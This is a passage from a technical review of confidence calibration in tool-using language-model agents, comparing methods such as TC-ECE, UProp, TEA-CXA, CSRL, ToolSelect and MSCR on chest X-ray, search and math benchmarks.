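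The result also depends on what counts as a successful step. In the coin example, each step has its own local goal. If a step instead counts as successful only when the whole task can still succeed afterwards, the run's success is by definition the product of the step outcomes, and the counterexample with opposite coin sides no longer applies. However, an agent cannot observe that kind of success while it is working.

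### Measurements on real runs

To measure both effects, Lin and colleagues first gave a model chains of four unrelated questions from mathematics and trivia datasets. The average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the confidences over a chain. In the one condition with measurable correlation between errors, overconfidence at the steps shifted the product by 0.468, and correlation shifted it by only 0.048. But the chains were designed to remove most sources of correlation.

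Correlation between steps mattered more in ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, where each action changes what the agent can do next. An expert planning program labeled each step correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan. Qwen3.5-9B had a 62% chance of getting all of the first 20 steps right, while multiplying the steps' separate success rates gives 49%. At 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%.

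The researchers also asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. To score these forecasts, they propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It is the usual expected calibration error, computed over the forecasts from all steps of all runs, with each run's final result as the outcome.

Pooling the steps can hide large errors. Suppose 90 of 100 runs succeed, and 25 of the 100, including all ten failures, are still going at a later step. An agent that forecasts an 84% chance of success at both the early and later steps has a TC-ECE of zero, because 105 of the 125 forecasts belong to successful runs. But the early forecasts are 6 percentage points too low, and the later ones are 24 too high, since only 15 of those 25 runs succeed. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average forecast minus the success rate separately for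 early and late steps. The table gives this difference in percentage points, and positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Agent and task | Runs that succeeded | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

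All four agents were much too confident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. This is probably partly because easy tasks finish early, so an agent still working after 40 steps is likely to be failing. The agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. In ALFWorld, a simple model that used only the step number separated successful runs from failures with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both Qwen and Llama. Qwen's own forecasts reached 0.53, and Llama's reached 0.29, which is worse than guessing.

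For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, recalibrating the pooled forecasts lowered the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. In ALFWorld, both agents' confidence in the current step was too low on average throughout the run, even while their forecasts for the whole task were far too high.

Overconfidence late in a run is harmful because there is little time left to act on a warning. The first wrong step in ALFWorld came 35% of the way through a run for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and the agents' average confidence in that step was about 85%. In roughly 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later returned to where it had been before the mistake, but it completed the task in only 10% (Qwen) and 8% (Llama) of those runs, often because it had used too many of its 50 steps.

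### Methods that combine the steps

The simplest ways to summarise confidence over a run are to take the last step's confidence, the average across steps or the minimum. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses all three. They can differ widely: if 49 steps have a confidence of 0.99 and one early step has 0.50, the last step's confidence is 0.99, the average is 0.98 and the minimum is 0.50, while the product of all 50 is 0.31.

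Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, gave some steps more weight than others. Their score for a run of *N* steps is

*U* = √((1/*N*) Σ (*W*ₙ*U*ₙ)²),

where *U*ₙ is the uncertainty in the words the agent wrote at step *n* and *W*ₙ is the step's weight. The weight depends on how far the agent has drifted from the question and how well each tool's reply fits the request. A model trained on hand-labelled runs converts these two distances into weights. With GPT-4o on StrategyQA, the AUROC was 0.71 for the best measure based on the final step, 0.72 for an unweighted version of the formula and 0.81 with the weights. On HotpotQA, the weights did not help (0.77, 0.78 and 0.78).

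*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tried a similar weighting, which beat the unweighted version in only 7 of 15 comparisons. The paper does not present this as a test of the original method, because its data had no separate record of the agent's thoughts and no labels for training the weights. A more basic limitation for learned tools is that the tool's mistake may not raise the step's weight, because a plausible wrong label fits the request as well as a correct one does.

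*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty of each decision into a part from the current step and a part inherited from earlier decisions. If an agent picks one of two patients at random and every later decision follows with certainty from that choice, the later decisions have no uncertainty of their own but inherit 0.69 nats. The method estimates the inherited part by running the task ten times, sampling ten alternative decisions at each step, and measuring how much the alternatives differ.

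This gave an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models on tasks in Linux, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points.

In *UProp*, Duan and colleagues include uncertainty about what to ask, which the strong tool approximation drops. But they leave out the callee's own uncertainty, which the approximation keeps, because they assume that the agent's decisions fully determine the environment's replies. Under this assumption, a classifier that returns the same wrong label on every run would look perfectly reliable.

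A different approach is to train a model on complete runs to predict whether a run succeeded. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with a logistic regression on 48 features. These are computed from the probabilities of the words the agent wrote, and include how the probabilities changed between steps and their values at the start and end.

| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, trained predictor | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trained predictor |
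|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration improved greatly, but the ability to tell good runs from bad ones hardly changed. The predictor may mostly have learned that success on this benchmark is rare. Predictors transferred poorly between some kinds of task. One trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, but one trained on MMLU-Pro, which is multiple-choice, had a calibration error of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. A predictor trained on seven benchmarks did better on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks, with an error of 0.118. One trained on GAIA itself had a slightly higher error (0.142) but a better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647).

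This method detects a callee's mistake only if the mistake changes how the caller writes. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points out that the caller assigns no word probabilities to a tool's reply, and that a misleading reply can make the next step look more certain. Mao proposes lowering the confidence carried forward after an unexpected kind of reply, such as an error or an empty result. This check would usually miss a silent error because the reply looks normal.

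### Passing doubt to the next step

Many of these methods are impractical for an operator who rents a model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that *SAUP* and *UProp* need repeated sampling, word probabilities or labelled runs, which are often unavailable. A less demanding option is to write each step's confidence, with a short explanation, into the history that the agent reads at the next step. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that this gave the best calibration among the variants compared, because it reduced overconfidence. For a learned tool, the operator could add the callee's recalibrated probability to the same history.

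A single score may not be enough for later steps because, as *LProp* (2026) argues, it doesn't show which alternatives were still possible. Suppose a classifier gives edema 60%, pneumonia 30% and a normal X-ray 10%, and a later test rules out edema. An agent that kept all three probabilities can revise them to 75% for pneumonia and 25% for a normal X-ray, provided the test doesn't change their relative likelihood. An agent that kept only "edema, 60%" knows its diagnosis was wrong but has to call the classifier again to find out what to consider next.

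## Can a caller learn which tool to trust?

A developer can train a caller to learn which tool to trust by giving it questions with known answers and rewarding it when its final answer is right. Systems trained this way have beaten the best single tool on chest X-ray questions by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. Some of that gain probably comes from reading the images better rather than judging the tools better, and similar training has left other callers trusting their tools too much or too little. The developer could instead give the caller a written record of each tool's past accuracy, which is simpler and easier to inspect but cruder.

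### Two tools that disagree

Huai and colleagues trained a caller, TEA-CXA, to choose between two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. The caller is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that handles text and images. It makes several attempts at each training question, and they instruct it to believe one tool at random when the two disagree. An attempt scores 1 for a right answer and up to 0.2 for following the required format. They train the caller with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score with the average for the same question and makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely.

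Suppose MedGemma is right, Lingshu is wrong, and the caller follows each tool in four of its eight attempts. The four attempts that follow MedGemma score 1.2 and the other four score 0.2, so the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The attempts that follow MedGemma get an advantage of (1.2 − 0.7)/0.5 = +1, and the others get −1. If all eight attempts give the same answer, every advantage is zero, so the caller learns which tool to trust almost entirely from cases where the tools disagree.

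The test used CheXbench, a set of 618 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Huai and colleagues trained the caller on two-thirds of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating the thirds so that each question was used for testing once.

| Method | All questions | Conflicts with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caller alone, untrained | 52.4% | n/a |
| MedGemma-4B | 66.7% | 43.7% |
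| Lingshu-7B | 70.2% | 56.3% |
| Best untrained caller with both tools | 69.6% | 57.5% |
| TEA-CXA | 73.8% | 63.8% |

The reported percentages imply 174 conflicts in which only one tool was right. Lingshu was right in 98 and MedGemma in 76, which gives the two tools' figures in the last column. The best untrained caller chose correctly in about 100, hardly better than always trusting Lingshu. TEA-CXA chose correctly in 111.

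TEA-CXA's lead of 11 questions could be luck. The 95% confidence interval for its 63.8% runs from about 56% to 71%, which includes the untrained caller's 57.5%. A paired comparison would be more precise, since both callers faced the same conflicts. Even then, the lead would be statistically significant only if the callers chose differently in about 25 conflicts or fewer. Huai and colleagues don't report error bars or how often the two callers chose differently.

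Nearly all of TEA-CXA's lead over the untrained caller also comes from just 55 of the 174 conflicts. The other 119 are from OpenI, one of the benchmark's three subsets, where the two tools were almost equally good. TEA-CXA chose correctly in 67 of those and the untrained caller in 66.

Better judgment about which tool to trust explains only part of the higher overall score. TEA-CXA answered 22 more questions correctly than Lingshu. Of these, 13 came from conflicts, and at least nine came from questions that both tools got wrong, so the caller must have found those answers itself. Training alone can improve a caller's reading of X-rays. When Huai and colleagues trained the same model without tools, its score rose from 52.4% to 62.8%. But when they combined the trained model's answers with those of the two tools, the result was right in only 54.6% of conflicts, so better reading is unlikely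 to explain all of TEA-CXA's success there.

The trained caller has an advantage because the training and test questions both come from CheXbench. In each round it could learn from about 116 conflicts, and it may have picked up which tool does better on that benchmark's question styles. That knowledge might not help at a new hospital.

### Six tools and unfamiliar X-rays

Gan and colleagues tested a trained caller on data from sources it had not seen. In their method, CSRL, the same Qwen model has six chest X-ray tools and estimates the probability that an image shows a particular finding. It can consult several tools before answering.

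They describe the room for improvement as a gap between two losses:

Δ = *R*(best single tool) − *R*(oracle).

The first term is the average loss from using the best single tool on every case, and the second is the lowest possible loss when the choice of tool can vary by case. The gap between them is easy to overstate, as is the Colombian law study's claim about what its 15 models "know". If an oracle counts as right whenever any tool is right, six tools that answer yes or no at random would give it an accuracy of 1 − 1/2⁶, or 98%.

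Most of the reward comes from the Brier score. A reported probability *p* earns 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the finding is present and 1 − *p*² if it is absent. An override reward adds 0.1 when the caller is right and the majority of its tools are wrong, and subtracts 0.1 when the caller is wrong and the majority are right. The table shows what the caller earns when four of six tools report no effusion and it either overrules them with a probability of 0.7 or follows them with 0.3.

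| Caller's answer | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (overrules the majority) | 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01 | 0.51 − 0.1 = 0.41 |
| 0.3 (follows the majority) | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Overruling increases the caller's expected reward only if an effusion is more likely than not. The override reward therefore doesn't encourage disagreement for its own sake, and the caller still does best by reporting its true probability. Gan and colleagues also trained more often on cases where the tools disagreed. Average accuracy over three datasets fell by 2.2 percentage points without this sampling and by 0.9 points without the override reward.

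The caller was trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, chest X-ray datasets from Stanford and Boston, and tested on held-out images from both and four other datasets. One baseline works like an explicit record, because for each finding it uses whichever tool did best on the training data. The table averages the results within each group of datasets. F1 matters here because many findings are rare.

| Method | Accuracy, training sources | Accuracy, other datasets | F1, training sources | F1, other datasets |
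|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXzero, the best single tool overall | 75% | 74% | 62 | 45 |
| Majority vote | 77% | 78% | 63 | 48 |
| Best tool for each finding | 80% | 70% | 66 | 44 |
| CSRL | 83% | 82% | 69 | 52 |

The record did better than the majority vote on the training sources and worse elsewhere. Its worst result was on RSNA, a pneumonia dataset, where it was right 49% of the time, compared with 75% for the vote and 77% for CSRL. Its scores there are identical to those of one tool, CheXagent, so it evidently sent every RSNA case to that tool. CheXagent had the highest accuracy of the six tools on both training sources, at about 80%, but did no better than chance on RSNA.

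Training doesn't protect a caller from this mistake if it can consult only one tool per case. When Gan and colleagues set that limit, the trained caller's accuracy on a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was 51%, the same as CheXagent's. Its scores on the training sources were also close to CheXagent's, which suggests that it had learned to call CheXagent nearly every time. With three tools, accuracy on the NIH data rose to 69%. Comparing several answers on each case seems to have worked better on new data than a learned preference for one tool, although comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the tools share.

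Three of the four datasets used to test unfamiliar data, including RSNA, take their images from the same NIH collection, so the evidence is narrower than the number of datasets suggests. One of the six tools was also trained on NIH images. The reward encourages the caller to give reliable probabilities, but Gan and colleagues report accuracy and F1 without calibration error, so it is unclear whether the probabilities are reliable.

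### Looking up how a tool did on similar cases

In *Picking the Right Specialist*, Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026) combined learning with a record of each model's predictions. Their method, ToolSelect, leaves the caller unchanged and trains a separate selector to pick one model from a pool. Each model's record contains 16 to 64 reference cases, each with an image, the true answer and the model's prediction. The selector gives more weight to the reference cases that most resemble the current X-ray.

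Suppose a classifier was right on 48 of its 64 reference cases, or 75%, but on only four of the ten that look most like the current image. A selector that uses overall accuracy would choose this classifier over one that is right 65% of the time, while a selector that gives similar cases more weight might not. Ten cases are weak evidence, however, and even an accuracy measured on all 64 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A selector has to learn from many other cases how much to rely on such small samples.

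Saha and colleagues tested ToolSelect on four kinds of chest X-ray task, with pools of 6 to 19 models. The last column shows the results of picking the best model for each case using the true answer.

| Task and measure | Best single model | Best rival selector | ToolSelect | Choice with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting findings, Open-I (F1) | 13.4 | 12.0 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| Detecting findings, VinDr-CXR (F1) | 24.8 | 24.4 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
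| Writing reports (F1 for clinical content) | 16.3 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 27.7 |
| Locating findings (overlap with the true region) | 40.7 | 45.9 | 50.1 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions (accuracy) | 63.2 | 63.7 | 72.0 | 96.5 |

ToolSelect did best on every task, but its large gains in detecting findings may come from learning to detect them itself rather than learning which tools to trust. Its selector was trained on Open-I and VinDr-CXR images, while the 17 detection models were trained on other data. The selector has its own image encoder and also receives each model's prediction for the current image. When two models disagree about whether a finding is present, choosing between them amounts to answering the question, so the selector could work out the answer from the image and pick any model that agrees. A classifier trained on the same images would show how much this contributes, but the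 baselines don't include one.

Lucky guesses also inflate the hindsight figure for multiple-choice questions. If each question has four options, 13 models guessing at random would reach 97.6%, slightly more than the 96.5% in the table.

The selector uses every model's prediction, so all the candidates have to run before it can choose. The method can improve accuracy, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls.

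### Does using a tool make a caller overconfident?

A caller can choose well between tools and still be too confident in its final answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this overconfidence depends on the kind of tool. In their pilot study, one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered general-knowledge questions with a search tool and mathematics problems with a code interpreter. On each benchmark, they compared the model working alone, the model prompted to use the tool, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use it.

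The table gives accuracy, followed by the model's average stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Benchmark | Alone | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
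| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and code lowered it. The differences between working alone and trained tool use were statistically significant. But the lowest confidence figure was still 0.868, so the model remained very confident in its wrong answers with either tool.

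Calibration depends on accuracy as well as on confidence in wrong answers. Prompting the model to use code on AIME 2024 lowered its confidence in wrong answers by about 5 percentage points but lowered its accuracy by 8, so its overall overconfidence probably didn't shrink. On MATH-500, confidence in wrong answers fell by 6 points and accuracy by 15. The evidence that code use reduced overconfidence is stronger after training, when accuracy also rose.

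Search can make calibration look better by the same reasoning. With search, the trained model's expected calibration error on Natural Questions was 0.528. Without search, the model was right only 15.5% of the time and about 88% confident when it was wrong, so its calibration error was probably around 0.7. Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers but also made many more answers right. On HotpotQA, where search raised accuracy less, the calibration error was probably about the same with and without it.

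Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools differ in the feedback they give. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model may become more confident simply because it searched. This fits the finding that callers notice error messages much more often than plausible wrong values. Like a search engine, an X-ray classifier nearly always returns a result. The pilot can't confirm this explanation because it tested search only on general-knowledge questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject could explain some of the difference.

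### Rewarding honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state better-calibrated confidence. One reward, which they adapted from earlier work, is

*R* = *c* − *λ*(*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* is the stated confidence and *λ* sets the weight on calibration. When *λ* is 1, a right answer with zero confidence earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns only 0.09 on average by trying and honestly reporting 0.3, which is barely more than it gets for a nonsense answer with zero confidence. With *λ* = 1/3, the honest attempt earns 0.23.

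Their own reward, MSCR, gives a right answer 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) and a wrong one −*β*₂*q*². A right answer therefore earns at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. If both weights equal *β*, this is the earlier reward with *λ* = *β*/(1 + *β*), multiplied by a constant. If they differ, reporting the true chance of being right no longer always maximizes the expected reward. With *β*₂ twice as large as *β*₁, a model that is 50% likely to be right gets the highest expected reward by reporting 33%.

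The table shows results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that the researchers did not use in training.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, *λ* = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MSCR | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy only | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
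| Qwen2.5-7B, *λ* = 1 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MSCR | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy only | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-4B, *λ* = 1 | 33.1% | 0.036 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-4B, MSCR | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.929 |

With *λ* = 1, the models became very well calibrated partly by giving up on questions they could have answered. MSCR removed 63% to 68% of the calibration error and kept accuracy about the same. The earlier reward with *λ* = 1/3 did almost as well, as the algebra suggests. The higher AUROC is better evidence that the models learned something than the lower calibration error, because rescaling the scores could not have raised AUROC. Xuan and colleagues compared MSCR with temperature scaling, but they fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to data, so the comparison shows little about what a good correction could do.

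A better search tool had a similar effect without retraining. The earlier tests used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With live web search, the 3-billion-parameter model trained only for accuracy was right 76% of the time, and its calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.213. A caller that is nearly always confident looks better calibrated with a better tool because it is right more often. MSCR also lowered calibration error with live search, but it lowered AUROC for two of the three models.

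Training with MSCR on mathematics reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024 problems. All the models were small, and the questions had short, checkable answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a later paper on language models in general, separates the accuracy and calibration objectives instead of adding them together, and reports that this improves calibration while preserving the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

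### Training that teaches too little trust, or too much

Rewarding right answers doesn't reliably teach a model when to trust a tool. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with reinforcement learning to solve math problems using code. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's result, and in more than half of those conflicts the model went with its own reasoning. For every model and dataset examined, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the model ignored a correct result from the code.

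Their remedy needs no retraining. A program takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token of the code it wrote. If this score is above a threshold, the program prompts the model to accept the code's output; otherwise, to reconsider it. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. The score measures the model's confidence in its request, which suits an interpreter that runs code faithfully, but it would not show whether an X-ray classifier had misread a good image.

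Yang and colleagues studied the opposite problem in search agents. They tried several training methods on three models that often repeated false search results. The most effective method showed the models pairs of responses to a false result and trained them to prefer the one that resisted it. This lowered the share of false answers they repeated from 83% to 78% for one model, and by less than 2 points for the other two. GRPO, which rewarded right answers whether or not the search results were correct, lowered the share for one model and raised it for two.

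The X-ray callers may have learned more because they could compare tools with different strengths. Yang and colleagues' models had only one source, and nothing about a question indicated whether the search results for it would be false, so the best they could do was rely more on their own knowledge.

### Learned trust or an explicit record?

An explicit record can be as simple as a table of how often each tool was right on each kind of case. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) describes a framework that stores the version, test results and execution status of each tool. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) describes notes drawn from past runs, with success rates and advice on when to use a tool. For learned tools, the record has to count how many answers were verified as correct rather than how many calls completed.

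A record needs less data and computing power than training, but it can still take hundreds of verified answers. If one tool is right in 60% of its conflicts with another, an operator needs about 194 conflicts to have an 80% chance of showing that it is right more than half the time. Conflicts in which only one tool was right made up 28% of the questions in Huai and colleagues' test, so at that rate the operator would need nearly 700 verified answers. Separate estimates for five kinds of question would take five times as many. A trained caller can apply what it learns from one kind of question to others, but Gan and colleagues' training used about 19,000 question prompts with 16 attempts at each. With a tenth of the training data, accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

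The record is also easier to check than what a trained caller has learned, which an operator can find out only by testing the caller. With the record, an operator can see that Lingshu leads MedGemma by 98 to 76, judge whether that lead is large enough to matter, and notice that the table has no entries for children. *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (2025) points out that when several tools would work, people usually can't see why a model chose one of them.

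But giving a language model the record doesn't mean the model will use it. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels. The models repeated the false answer 74% of the time when the stated reliability was 0.95 and 72% of the time when it was 0.10. The labels "High" and "Low" made slightly more difference, at 75% and 70%. A program that calculates the odds or chooses the tool would make better use of the same numbers.

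A record can also stop a caller from overreacting to recent experience. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) uses a scenario in which one export tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and another in 145 of 240, but the better one has just failed. Failures are logged as independent, one-off events. Adding the latest failure to the log would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so the caller should use that tool again.

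A success rate calculated from all past runs responds slowly when a tool changes. If an update lowered the better tool's success rate to 60%, the full record would still show about 79% after 60 more runs. If each new run reduced the weight of all earlier runs by 2%, the estimate would be about 67%, but it would also fluctuate more. Starting a new record for each version avoids mixing results from the old and new versions, but leaves the operator with little evidence at first. A trained caller has no record to reset, and would rely on the updated tool as much as before until someone retrained the caller.

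A caller that updates its trust automatically usually sees results only for the tool it chose. If it abandons a tool after a bad run, it may never discover that the developers have fixed it. *RATED* (2026) treats this as a contextual bandit problem, in which a system must balance using the tool that looks best against trying others to learn more about them. The system receives a single yes or no as feedback after each call. For an X-ray classifier, that answer would have to come from a confirmed diagnosis, which could take weeks.

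Both approaches can fail when the inputs change, as the record did on RSNA and the trained caller did when it could use only one tool. Reference cases like those in ToolSelect make tool updates easier to handle, because an operator can run the new version on the same 16 to 64 images, whose true answers are already known, and replace the old predictions. A new hospital is harder to handle, because the stored images may not resemble those of its patients. The operator then needs newly labelled cases to extend the record or retrain the caller.
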